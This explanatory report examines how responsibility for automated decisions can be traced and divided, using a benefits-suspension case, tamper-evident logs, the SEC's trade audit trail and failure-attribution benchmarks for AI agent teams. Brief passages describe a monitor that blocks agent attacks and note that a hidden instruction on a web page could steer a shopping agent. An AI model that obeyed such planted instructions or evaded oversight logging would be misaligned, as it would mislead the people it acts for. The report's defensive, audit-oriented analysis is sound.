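The third condition comes with a proposition about missing fields. Suppose the agency requires a caseworker to see the score before she agrees to a suspension. To check whether she did, an auditor needs to know what the screen showed. If that field is missing from every relevant entry in every log, the auditor can't determine whether she complied, and more entries of the same kind won't help. The rule is then undecidable, because deciding whether someone followed it requires the relevant entries, taken together, to contain every field it depends on.

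Nian and colleagues say that this isn't deep. It is also slightly too strong for rules with several parts. If the rule required two caseworkers to agree and the log showed that only one did, the agency broke it, whatever was on the screen. A missing field always prevents proof of compliance but doesn't always prevent proof of a breach. The practical lesson is still sound: an agency should start with the rules a tribunal would apply and work out the fields from those, since a gap in a log's design affects every case it records.

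Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, turns a similar idea into a test that a program can run. For each action in the record, an auditor must be able to determine which rules applied, where the system checked them, the result of each check and how the system responded. Besanson wrote a prototype checker and tried it on a simulated purchasing task. He also points out that a system can be auditable against the wrong specification. For example, if the benefits agency's only rule is "suspend when the label is high risk", the record of the 0.62 case will show full compliance.

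### Changing a record afterwards

Suppose that after the claimant complains, someone at the platform firm changes the stored score from 0.62 to 0.82. Nian and colleagues describe four levels of protection against this. At level 0 there is no protection, and nobody will notice the change. At level 1 the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but nothing ties each entry to its original content. Level 2 adds a chain of hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data, and it changes if the data does. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so altering a score breaks the links after it. At level 3 the system also signs the entries cryptographically, so a tribunal can check them without relying on the firm's system.

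Even at level 3, a signature shows only that an entry hasn't changed since it was signed, not that it was correct. Signing old records now can't show that nobody altered them last year. A firm that holds its own signing key could also alter an entry, rewrite the log from that point onwards and sign it all again. This could go undetected unless someone outside the firm already had a copy of a later fingerprint. The agency could ask the platform firm to send it a fingerprint every night.

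Protection of this sort takes little computing time. Nian and colleagues draw on Aegis, a program that intercepts each action an AI agent is about to take, checks it against a set of rules, and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It also writes a signed and chained entry for each action. Over 1,000 consecutive actions, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds, while a language model usually takes one to thirty seconds to respond. For a caseworker's 400 recommendations a day, the median delay adds up to about three seconds. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless actions. Its entries record which program acted and in which session, but not the full chain of authority behind the action, so it would only partly meet Mishra and Sharad's requirements.

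### If the log is missing

Some of the team behind *Auditable Agents* also tested whether an investigator can recover anything when the logs are missing. They had teams of four to six AI agents produce a text together. While each agent wrote, a program shifted its word choices in a statistical pattern that depended on a secret key, too slightly for a reader to notice. Someone with the keys could later slide a window along the finished text, score each stretch against each agent's pattern, and look for the points where the best match changed.

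The method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent, depending on how the team was organised. It also recovered most of the order in which the agents' passages followed one another, scoring between 0.91 and 0.95 on a similarity scale. When the researchers removed every agent identifier, successful attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, while other methods scored 0% to 4.2%. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the result is impressive only if the measure is stricter than the share of correct guesses, as the other methods' near-zero scores suggest.

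This can partly make up for a lost log, but only if somebody has built the pattern into the agents beforehand and kept the keys. It identifies who wrote a passage, but not what they knew or which rule they followed. It would do little for the benefits chain, where the outputs are a number and a few two-word phrases, too short to carry a statistical pattern.

*Auditable Agents* acknowledges that all its evidence comes from tools that members of its team developed. Nobody has yet audited a single deployed system against all five conditions. The paper's survey of current practice counts 617 security weaknesses in six open-source agent projects, which suggests that careful record-keeping isn't a priority there but doesn't measure it directly.

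### Reasons and private thoughts

The reason for the decision is the field a claimant will care about most, and it is the least reliable. If the agency asks the caseworker for her reason when the appeal arrives six weeks later, she will probably write the best justification she can think of, and may sincerely believe it. Asking her when she decides is better, but a caseworker with 63 seconds per case will pick "meets high-risk criteria" from a menu if there is one, and the official will learn nothing from it.

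The other fields can at least expose some bad reasons. If the caseworker writes that the score was high, but her screen never showed a score, that wasn't her reason. The time of the entry shows whether she wrote the reason before or after the complaint.

When software attaches written reasons to a recommendation, the file should record where they came from. If the workflow firm has a language model write "suspended because of irregular income", that sentence is a new output with its own input, model version and time. It does not give the basis of the decision unless the fraud model used irregular income, but an official who finds it in the file without a record of its origin could easily assume that it does.

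Some relevant information never enters a system. Singh and colleagues say that no technical method can observe employees' intentions and thoughts. A manager who tells her staff over lunch not to delay suspensions can change decisions across the office without leaving a record. Written targets and instructions, like those the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce, are often the closest available evidence.

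### Privacy and secrecy

A record that protects a claimant also contains personal information about her, and in the benefits chain four organisations would each hold part of it. Nian and colleagues accept that full records can conflict with laws requiring organisations to keep as little personal data as possible, and they haven't worked out which privacy techniques leave a record good enough for an audit. *Agent-Native Applications* suggests redaction, time limits or summaries, but each removes information that an audit may need. According to the proposition about missing fields, if the agency redacts a field on which a rule depends, nobody can prove compliance with that rule afterwards.

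Fingerprints can ease the conflict. *ClinGuard* includes a fingerprint of the context in its decision record, and the supplier could similarly keep a fingerprint of the claimant's record instead of a copy. If the agency later produces the record, the official can calculate its fingerprint to check whether the model received the same record. This works only if the agency has kept the original. A fingerprint also doesn't keep short items secret. A score from 0 to 1 with two decimal places has only 101 possible values, so anyone could calculate the fingerprint of each and look for the match. Combining the score with a secret random number before calculating the fingerprint would prevent that.

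The caseworker has a privacy interest too. A record of what was on her screen and how long she looked at it can protect her from unfair blame, but her manager could also use it to time her work.

None of the fields requires source code, so trade secrets are less of an obstacle than firms may claim. The supplier would have to disclose that version 3.1 produced the score, and keep a working copy so that an independent expert could rerun it. The platform firm has a better case for keeping its cut-off from the public, since people might adjust what they report to stay under it, but it could still show the cut-off to an auditor. Singh and colleagues similarly expect regulators to see more than others.

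### Who pays, and who has reason to share

Storage costs very little. At Mishra and Sharad's 588 bytes per event, five entries for each of 400 cases take up about 1.2 megabytes a day, not counting the claimants' files. Staff time costs more. Spending 20 seconds typing a reason for each of 400 cases would take the caseworker about two and a quarter hours of her seven-hour day, leaving her less time to look at the cases. The agency could ask for a written reason only where the score is close to the cut-off, but it would need to obtain the score first.

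The records also have to be readable. Singh and colleagues warn that provenance data quickly becomes too complex for most people to use, and that a claimant may only want to know which organisations took part, while a regulator needs far more detail. Somebody therefore has to write software that can present the same records at either level of detail.

Firms' incentives may be the largest obstacle to keeping these records. The entries concern duties that carry penalties, and a firm often has to write the entries that could harm it. If the platform firm doesn't record that it removed the score, the official may never find out. Other firms, such as the supplier, have a reason to keep records. The supplier would probably be glad to show that it sent a modest 0.62 and that someone else turned it into "high risk". Singh and colleagues expect some firms to keep records for this purpose.

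The result is likely to be several partial records, each favourable to its owner. Nian and colleagues list an open problem in which several parties each hold part of a trail, with separate guarantees of integrity, and must reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the whole. Some industries and laws already require firms to keep or share such records. Elsewhere this depends on contracts, and Singh and colleagues suggest that organisations could make access to these records a condition of doing business. The benefits agency can put that condition in its contract with the platform firm. It has no contract with the supplier, so it would also have to require the platform firm to demand the same records from the supplier.

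## Which industries already trace decisions across firms, and at what cost?

US law requires brokers and exchanges across the industry to report their part in each share order to one shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, whereas a contract binds only one supplier at a time. An order is an instruction rather than a recommendation, but it also passes through a chain of firms, which may split it, merge it with other orders or add conditions. British advertisers have tried to trace their money through a similar chain without legal backing. Technology and payment firms have designed signed records for purchases by AI agents.

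### Five months to reconstruct an afternoon

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell about 5% in five minutes and soon recovered. More than 300 shares and funds fell over 60%, and some that had been trading at $30 or more sold for a penny or less. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the cause.

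Many traders suspected that buyers had suddenly withdrawn. To check, SEC staff needed the order books for thousands of stocks, which list the offers to buy and sell waiting at each moment. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator each kept separate records in different formats. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), which adopted the rule behind the database, describes two main problems in combining them. Staff could not remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence.

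Combining records from several firms can count the same order more than once or put events in the wrong sequence. If a customer's order for 1,000 shares goes through two brokers to an exchange, three sets of records each contain an order for 1,000 shares, and adding them up suggests demand for 3,000. If the exchange's clock runs a tenth of a second behind the broker's, the sale may appear to come before the order that caused it.

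The staff instead used order-book data from four exchanges, more than 5.3 billion records. Rebuilding the day took them nearly five months and covered an estimated 90% of trading and orders. The CFTC had finished its own detailed analysis by early July, but it was studying one futures contract, which trades on a single exchange. Together, the two analyses established the sequence of events accurately enough to show that buyers had disappeared from the futures market before they disappeared from the share market.

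The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the final report to 30 September. Mary Schapiro, then head of the SEC, said processing the data took four months. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves National Market System to Better Track Trades* (2012) quotes her as saying that it took dozens of economists, financial professionals and data specialists to process data from a few hours of trading.

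The SEC proposed its new rule 20 days after the crash, but an official told Markets Media that the agency had largely prepared the proposal beforehand. Ordinary investigations had already shown the need for it. Under the brokers' existing system, one firm could report sending an order to a second firm that had no record of receiving it, and neither had to correct the mismatch. The same customer could also appear under different names at different brokers, which made it hard to catch anyone who spread a manipulative scheme across several accounts.

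### How the trail links an order

The SEC first wanted every order to carry one number throughout its life. It dropped that requirement after comments from the industry, and the final rule, Rule 613, requires only that the database be able to link all the events in an order's life. Each firm therefore keeps its own order numbers, and the database links them through reports of the hand-offs between firms. In a simplified, invented case, the reports might look like this.

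| Firm | Its own number | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Broker A | A17 | took the order from a customer, sent it to Broker B with reference 301 |
| Broker B | B52 | received reference 301 from Broker A, sent it to the exchange with reference 777 |
| Exchange | E9 | received reference 777 from Broker B, carried out the trade |

The database matches the two mentions of 301 and the two of 777, then gives the whole sequence its own number. The SEC calls this a "daisy chain". Because sender and receiver both report, a missing report leaves an unmatched reference that someone can investigate. Brokers' groups have asked the SEC to drop some of this double reporting to save money.

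Customers also have a code. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the broker converts the customer's social security number into another value and sends only that value to a separate part of the database. The database then converts that value into a customer code. A person who trades through three brokers should get the same code at all three because the starting number is the same. This works less well for foreigners, who may give different brokers different identity documents and end up with several codes.

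Firms must report by 8 a.m. on the day after a trade, and they hear about errors by noon. They have until the third day to send corrections, and regulators get the corrected, linked data by 8 a.m. on the sixth day. The SEC would still have to analyse a crash, but it wouldn't have to spend months assembling the records first.

Firms must also synchronise their clocks. Investigators could reconstruct the last minute before the Überlingen collision second by second, but trading records need finer timing because computers can send a great many orders in a second. Somewhat surprisingly, some of the clock rules have never applied to the exchanges themselves. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that a November 2026 proposal would extend them to the exchanges.

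### What it costs

The exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024, twelve years after the SEC adopted the rule. The 2016 plan projected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the database took in 154 trillion events in 2024. That is roughly 610 billion per trading day, over a hundred times the number of records that SEC staff struggled with in 2010. Options trading accounts for much of the growth. The median daily number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

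The SEC estimated in 2016 that the database would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges first budgeted over $248 million for 2025, later cut that to about $188 million, and have budgeted about $156 million for 2026. At the 2024 volume, the 2026 budget works out to roughly a dollar per million events. That excludes what firms spend preparing their reports, an amount the SEC was still asking them for in April 2026.

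Some of the savings came from keeping less data. In March the SEC (2026) allowed the exchanges to delete all data older than three years and stop producing provisional links between events unless a regulator asks for them. It expected the whole package to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. The exchanges may also delete options market makers' quotes, a very large category, after six months. An investigator who opens a case four years after a trade will have to ask each broker for its own records, as investigators did before the database existed.

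### Who pays and who controls it

The exchanges and the brokers have fought for years over who pays for the database. A 2023 SEC order split the cost between them but let the exchanges pass their share on to the brokers. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association, a trade group, challenged the order, and a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 (Eleventh Circuit, 2025). According to the law firm Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model*, the court found that the order contradicted the SEC's earlier approvals and let the exchanges shift the full cost to brokers and their customers. The exchanges then kept the database running on reserves they had collected under that order.

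In March 2026 the SEC approved a new formula that splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. It bars exchanges from charging brokers a separate fee to recover their third, and brokers can be billed for the database only until the end of March 2028. The trade group went back to court within days. A separate lawsuit in Texas challenges the SEC's authority to require the database at all.

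Control of the database is as contentious as its cost. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, own it jointly, and a FINRA subsidiary runs it. Each exchange has one vote, and FINRA has complained that four groups of affiliated exchanges hold 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers pay part of the bill but can only advise. The SEC can't simply give them votes because of a court ruling in another case.

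On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) database and pay for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same information as now. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, had called for this in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* as a cure for "insular decision making" and overspending. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

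Congress would then have a say over the budget, but investors would probably still pay, because the SEC by law recovers its annual funding through fees on the exchanges. In practice, the exchanges pass those fees on to their members, who pass them on to their customers.

### Who may look

Only authorised staff at the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA may use the data, and only for regulatory work. A customer who thinks a broker mishandled her order has to persuade one of these bodies to check the data.

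The original plan would have let those staff see who she was, because the database would have held customers' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers. Critics saw this as an intrusion on everyone who trades. In 2020 the SEC allowed the exchanges to leave out social security numbers and birth dates, and in February 2025 it allowed them to leave out most Americans' names and addresses. In January 2026 it dropped the requirement to hold customer details altogether. Project 2025, a conservative policy manifesto to which the current SEC chairman contributed, had called for abolishing the database. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* describes the November proposal as a step back from that.

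Regulators can still follow one customer's code across brokers, then ask a broker for the customer's name through an older request system or by email. This is slower than the original plan, and the SEC concedes that it may cost brokers more. But it is a decent compromise, since staff need a specific reason to identify the person behind a pattern of trades. The exchanges have also raised the idea of dropping the customer codes. That would do more damage, because regulators would then need names from many brokers before they could see the pattern. The New York Stock Exchange said it needed the codes to do its job as a regulator.

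CNA reports that the SEC has cited the data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million front-running scheme (front-running is trading ahead of orders you know are coming).

### What the trail leaves out

The most important gap is probably where orders merge. A broker may combine several customers' orders into one "representative order" and trade that. Some firms keep customers' orders in one computer system and trade through another that isn't directly connected to it. The SEC has excused these firms until January 2028 from linking the combined order to the customers behind it. An investigator can follow these firms' combined orders to the exchange but may not be able to follow them back to the customers.

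A firm can give an exchange some instructions through the settings of its connection, for example never to forward its orders elsewhere. Like a system prompt, such a setting affects everything that passes through but isn't visible in any single message. Since January 2026 only the firm that receives the order has to report these settings, so nobody can compare its report with the sender's. Firms are also exempt from reporting certain spoken offers on exchange floors until the end of July 2030.

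The SEC accepted these gaps because it judged that filling them would cost too much or that firms needed more time. Another gap is by design, since firms report the price, size, type and route of an order but not why the customer, or the customer's software, wanted to trade. In the flash crash, a complete trail would have shown sooner who stopped buying and when, but the SEC would still have had to ask them why.

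### Advertisements that nobody could match

When someone opens a web page, software often auctions the advertising space before the page loads. The advertiser's money may pass through an agency, a buying platform and a selling platform, and the publisher receives what is left. ISBA, which represents British advertisers, hired the accountancy firm PwC to trace this money and published the results in May 2020 as the *Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study*.

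PwC collected data on 267 million advertisements that 15 advertisers placed with 12 publishers, but could match only 31 million of them (12%) from one end of the chain to the other. The firms stored their data in different formats, and no regulator could order anyone to hand it over. Contracts often left it unclear whether an advertiser was entitled to see the records of its own purchases, so getting permission took much of the effort.

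For the advertisements that PwC matched, publishers received 51% of what advertisers spent. Known fees accounted for most of the rest, but PwC could not attribute 15% of the money to anyone. That 15% might include fees missing from the data, currency conversion and space that one platform resold to another, as well as anything improper, though newspapers treated it as a scandal. The 88% of advertisements that PwC could not match are more worrying for anyone who wants to trace a decision, because PwC could not follow the money spent on them at all, and there is no reason to assume that they resembled the matched ones.

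ISBA and PwC repeated the exercise and reported in January 2023 that the unattributed share had fallen to 3% and publishers' share had risen to 65%. Between the two studies, an industry group drew up a standard list of data fields and a standard letter giving auditors permission to see them. These probably helped, but the second study examined a different set of advertisements, and firms that agree to an audit may keep better records than the rest. The improvement also depends on firms cooperating with auditors. Unlike the SEC, an advertiser has no standing database to consult when something goes wrong.

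### A signature before each purchase

When an AI agent shops for someone, it can be unclear who authorised the payment, since card systems generally assume that a person approved it. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with the backing of more than 60 companies, including Mastercard and PayPal. Backing a protocol requires little commitment, so the number of backers doesn't indicate how many purchases use it.

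The protocol relies on three signed records called mandates. Suppose a woman tells her agent to buy a particular winter coat if the price falls below $120 before Friday.

1. The intent mandate records her instruction, with its price limit and deadline. She signs it in advance because she won't be there to approve the purchase.
2. The cart mandate lists the exact item and price. The shop signs it, which commits the shop to that offer. If she is present, she signs it as well.
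3. The payment mandate goes to the card network and her bank. It tells them that an agent took part and whether she was present.

Each record refers to the others, so changing the cart after she approves it would break the link. If she later disputes a charge of $118, her bank can check whether she gave the instruction, whether the purchase stayed within it, and whether the shop charged what it offered. Nobody has to match separate logs afterwards, the way PwC did.

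The mandates record only delegation, so they don't show why an agent chose a particular shop. If the same coat was on sale elsewhere for $80, every signature would still be valid, even if a paid placement or a hidden instruction on a web page had influenced the agent. Careless instructions are also a problem, because someone who signs "buy whatever I need for the trip" has authorised almost anything. The protocol has no equivalent of the SEC's database, so each party keeps its own copies of the mandates, and a regulator who wanted to know whether one agent was overcharging thousands of people would have to collect them.

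### What the tracing depended on

Compulsion made the biggest difference to coverage. The SEC can require reports from unwilling firms, whereas PwC saw only what firms agreed to share. Even with compulsion, the database was not finished until twelve years after the rule. The drop from 15% to 3% in advertising suggests that customers can make some progress without compulsion, and the benefits agency is in a stronger position than a single advertiser because it pays for the whole chain.

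A common identifier also matters, but it doesn't have to be the same along the whole chain. The securities database needs only a reference shared by each pair of neighbouring firms. The fraud model's supplier and the platform firm could likewise share a reference for each score, and the platform firm and the workflow firm could share one for each label. Each firm would then have to agree references only with the firms it already deals with, and most firms can't see much further along the chain than that.

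The benefits chain can use less accurate clocks because its steps are minutes or hours apart. A clock that is a few seconds off would rarely put them in the wrong order. The agency might need more accurate clocks if it had to know which of two caseworkers clicked first.

Choosing who holds the records is harder. The exchanges own a database that regulators also use to police them, which partly explains the quarrels over votes and fees. PwC had no share in the advertising money it was tracing, but it could not demand data. In the benefits case, the agency would be the cheapest holder because it already has the claimants' files, but some of the records would be evidence against it. A public auditor could instead hold the records under case codes and leave the names with the agency.

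## Once the record is complete, how can responsibility be divided?

Suppose the suspension in the benefits case was wrong and cost the claimant £900, and a public auditor has a complete record of what each system and person did. The auditor still has to work out how much of the loss to attribute to each. Measures from law, computer science and economics give three different answers.

To keep the arithmetic short, we can treat the chain as one rule, under which the payment stops if the "high risk" label is present and at least one caseworker agrees. In this case the label was present and both caseworkers agreed.

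### One suspension, three answers

Lawyers often start with the "but for" test, which counts a contribution only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The label counts under this test because the workflow tool would have proposed nothing without it. Neither caseworker's click counts, because either one was enough on its own. If the agency had bought a second platform that gave the claimant the same label, no contribution would count, because removing any single one would not have changed the outcome.

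Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure responsibility by degree instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. In their election example, if a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone. If he wins 11–0, no single supporter could have, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody elected him. They therefore define the degree of responsibility as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to be different before the outcome depended on a given contribution. In the 6–5 vote, *N* is 0, so each supporter's degree is 1. In the 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides first, so each supporter's degree is 1/6.

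In the benefits case, the payment already depends on the label, so the label's degree of responsibility is 1. The payment would depend on the first caseworker's click only if her colleague declined. That is one change, so her degree is 1/2, and so is her colleague's.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of people gain by cooperating. The method adds the three contributions one at a time, in every possible order, and in each order credits the one whose addition stops the payment. Each contribution's share of responsibility is its average credit across all the orders.

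| Order of arrival | Contribution that stops the payment |
|---|---|
| label, first caseworker, second caseworker | first caseworker |
| label, second caseworker, first caseworker | second caseworker |
| first caseworker, label, second caseworker | label |
| second caseworker, label, first caseworker | label |
| first caseworker, second caseworker, label | label |
| second caseworker, first caseworker, label | label |

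The label completes the set in four orders out of six, and each caseworker does so in one.

| Contribution | "But for" test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High risk" label | counts | 1 | 2/3 |
| First caseworker | does not count | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Second caseworker | does not count | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Total | | 2 | 1 |

The "but for" test changes one contribution and holds the rest fixed, so if two people's contributions were each enough to produce the outcome, it identifies neither as a cause. The degree of responsibility allows other changes too, but it is lower the more of them are needed before a person's contribution makes a difference. The Shapley value considers every combination of contributions and makes the shares add up to 1, so a larger share for the label leaves a smaller share for the caseworkers.

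An agency that wants to prevent the next wrong suspension can start with the "but for" test, because it identifies each contribution that could have been changed on its own to save the payment. The degree of responsibility is better at showing how much duplication a system contains. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to check fault tolerance, since a component with a degree of 1 can change the outcome by itself. Engineers usually want low degrees so that no single failure changes the outcome, but a claimant should want the caseworkers to have high ones, because a degree of 1/2 means that one caseworker's refusal won't save her payment. If the agency required both caseworkers to agree, the "but for" test would count all three contributions, each would have a degree of 1, and the Shapley value would give each a third of the responsibility.

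The degree of responsibility also seems to fit how people judge members of a group. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, using a triangle-counting game, in which the degree of responsibility predicted participants' judgements better than a simple counterfactual test did. But it can't be used to divide a bill, because the degrees in the benefits case add up to 2 rather than 1. The Shapley value can be used this way. It would charge £600 of the £900 to the platform firm, which applied the label, and £150 for each caseworker, which the agency would presumably pay as their employer.

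### Order and detail

These results treat the two clicks as simultaneous. Suppose the record shows that the first caseworker clicked at 10:41, the payment stopped at once, and her colleague's click at 10:55 changed nothing. In a similar example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. Once the model includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree of responsibility is 0. Suzy's is 1, or 1/2 if the model excludes the case where she doesn't throw and Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses. By the same reasoning, the caseworker who clicked at 10:55 has no responsibility for the suspension. The Shapley calculation above would still give her 1/6, because it averages over orders that never happened.

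The Shapley value also depends on how finely the auditor divides the chain. Suppose the auditor lists the score, the label rule and the workflow rule separately, since the payment needed all three. A caseworker now completes the set only if she arrives after all three and before her colleague, which happens in 6 of the 120 possible orders. Each caseworker's share falls to 5%, and each of the three software firms gets 30%. The platform firm's bill drops from £600 to £270 although it did the same thing. The degrees of responsibility stay at 1 for each piece of software and 1/2 for each caseworker.

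The calculation also doesn't limit the list to parties who might be at fault. If a second job raised the claimant's score, it was as necessary to the suspension as the label was, and adding it to the list would charge her £210 of her own £900. She should pay nothing, because taking a second job breaches no duty to anyone, but that reason comes from outside the calculation.

### Why a causal share is not blame

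Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. They define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility she should have expected, given what she believed before she acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds a live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks the bullet equally likely to be in any rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

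The same method works for the first caseworker. Suppose she believes that one flagged claimant in ten is honest, and that her colleague will agree half the time. If a claimant is honest, her click has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 when her colleague agrees and 1 when he doesn't, or 3/4 on average. Multiplying by the one-in-ten chance that the claimant is honest gives a degree of blame of 0.075. If she knew that six flagged claimants in ten were honest, the same click with the same effect would have a degree of blame of 0.45.

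The degree of blame depends on whether the calculation uses what the caseworker believed or what she should have known. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had never heard of the danger, he has no blame when judged by his own beliefs. But a lawyer could reply that the danger was well documented and that he should have checked the patient's blood pressure, and on that basis his blame would be quite high. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so choosing between them means deciding what the doctor's duty was. If the agency knew that six in ten were honest and never told its caseworkers, most of the blame belongs with whoever kept the figure from them.

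The formula does not account for control. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, and say that moral judgements need both. A caseworker whose screen offered only an "agree" button could have the same degree of blame as one with a full set of choices and an hour to think. The degree of blame also does not measure whether the act was wrong, since a caseworker who correctly stops a fraudster's payment is fully responsible for stopping it.

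People's sense of what is normal also affects which causes they name, so *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) includes normality in its definition of a cause. An auditor who finds that caseworkers always click "agree" may therefore overlook the clicks and name the unusual cut-off as the cause. That could be fair to the caseworkers, but it could also excuse a bad habit because everybody shares it.

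### Asking a model who was at fault

Reading a full record takes a long time, so researchers have tried giving the job to language models, testing them on teams of AI agents, whose logs are easy to collect. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 such teams. Three experts spent 23 to 31 hours each marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in every run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. A step qualifies as decisive under the "but for" test, meaning that a correct action there would have turned failure into success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts as decisive.

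The best method for identifying the responsible agent gave a model the whole log at once and was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the decisive step had the model read one step at a time, but it was right only 14.2% of the time. In runs of more than about 90 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero.

Leading results from 2026 are much better, but they vary a great deal with the kind of failure.

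| Failed runs | Responsible agent | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 runs, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, the same runs, 2026 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| 220 natural failures with full records, 2026 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 1,140 long runs, 2026 | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| 6,257 runs with planted errors, 2026 | 85.1% | 88.5% |

The new figures for Who&When come from Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*. Their program works back from the final result through the hand-offs. It shows the model, here Claude Sonnet 5.5, those steps in detail and only an outline of the rest. The improvement is real but a little smaller than it looks, because the 2025 figures give short and long runs equal weight. They also average results from tests that did and did not give the model the correct answer to the team's task, while Luo and colleagues always supplied the answer. With equal weighting of runs, their 46.2%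 would be 42.6%.

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, found the decisive step in 47.6% of short runs and 34.5% of long ones, using a small open model without the answers. They explain that the step is hard to find because later steps can look much worse, as in one run where an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page and then tried to recover.

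Simply asking a stronger model what caused a failure helps more with identifying the agent than the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of long runs and the right step in 36%. This is partly because an agent may act dozens of times in a run, so a model can name the right agent but the wrong step. On 126 shorter runs, *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 identified the right step 45% to 50% of the time. Long runs remain difficult for specialised methods too. The 24.1% in the table is from *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), where the decisive error typically came 48 steps before the end.

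Tests on planted errors can overstate how well a program finds real ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program on labelled failures. It found 88.5% of the errors that researchers had planted, but 27% of those in natural failures. It still found about 87% of the planted errors when the researchers hid the content words, which suggests that planted errors leave traces in the form of the text that real ones may not. On agent software it had not seen in training, the program did no better overall than always choosing the last step.

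*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a fuller record makes the decisive step easier to identify. Accuracy was 17% with logs that contained only what each agent wrote, and 30% with logs that also contained its instructions and what it had received. Accuracy reached 33% when the investigating program could also rerun the system to test possible explanations.

Chen and colleagues also use a different rule for deciding who was at fault. If a later agent was supposed to catch an error and missed it, they attribute the failure to that agent, because the team could still have recovered until then. In the benefits chain, the rule used in Who&When would probably point to the cut-off or the fraud model. Chen and colleagues' rule would point to the first caseworker who agreed, if checking the label was her job and she had the means to do so. The record is the same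 under both rules, so accuracy means agreement with experts who have already adopted a view about duty. Even experts using the same rule often marked different steps at first.

A tribunal couldn't rely on a tool that identifies the wrong step more than half the time, but an investigator could use one to decide where to look first. On 126 natural failures, the three steps that Duan and colleagues' program ranked highest included the decisive one 78% of the time, compared with 35% for a random choice. Zhang and colleagues found that their 2025 methods, though often wrong about individual runs, correctly identified the agent that failed most often across many runs. A supplier could use that to choose which component to repair. However, a tool's finding about who is responsible is itself an automated recommendation, and a busy auditor may accept it as readily as a busy caseworker accepts a recommendation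 to suspend a payment.

### The responsibility gap

Better attribution doesn't help if nobody deserves the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn from experience would create such cases. Holding someone responsible for a machine normally assumes that they can predict and control what it does. If the machine changes its own behaviour after release, its makers and operators may no longer be able to do either, so blaming them would be unfair. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

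Matthias's argument is strongest for a system that keeps learning after release. An AI researcher interviewed for *No One to Blame*, the 2026 paper that examined OpenClaw, asked whether the developer is still accountable after a model has been learning on its own for six months. But people can know that a system will make mistakes without knowing which ones. The fraud model's supplier can't tell which honest claimants will score above 0.60, but it can measure how many do. Using a system without measuring that is a choice, and people can be to blame for it. The argument also doesn't explain the benefits case, since version 3.1 doesn't change after release.

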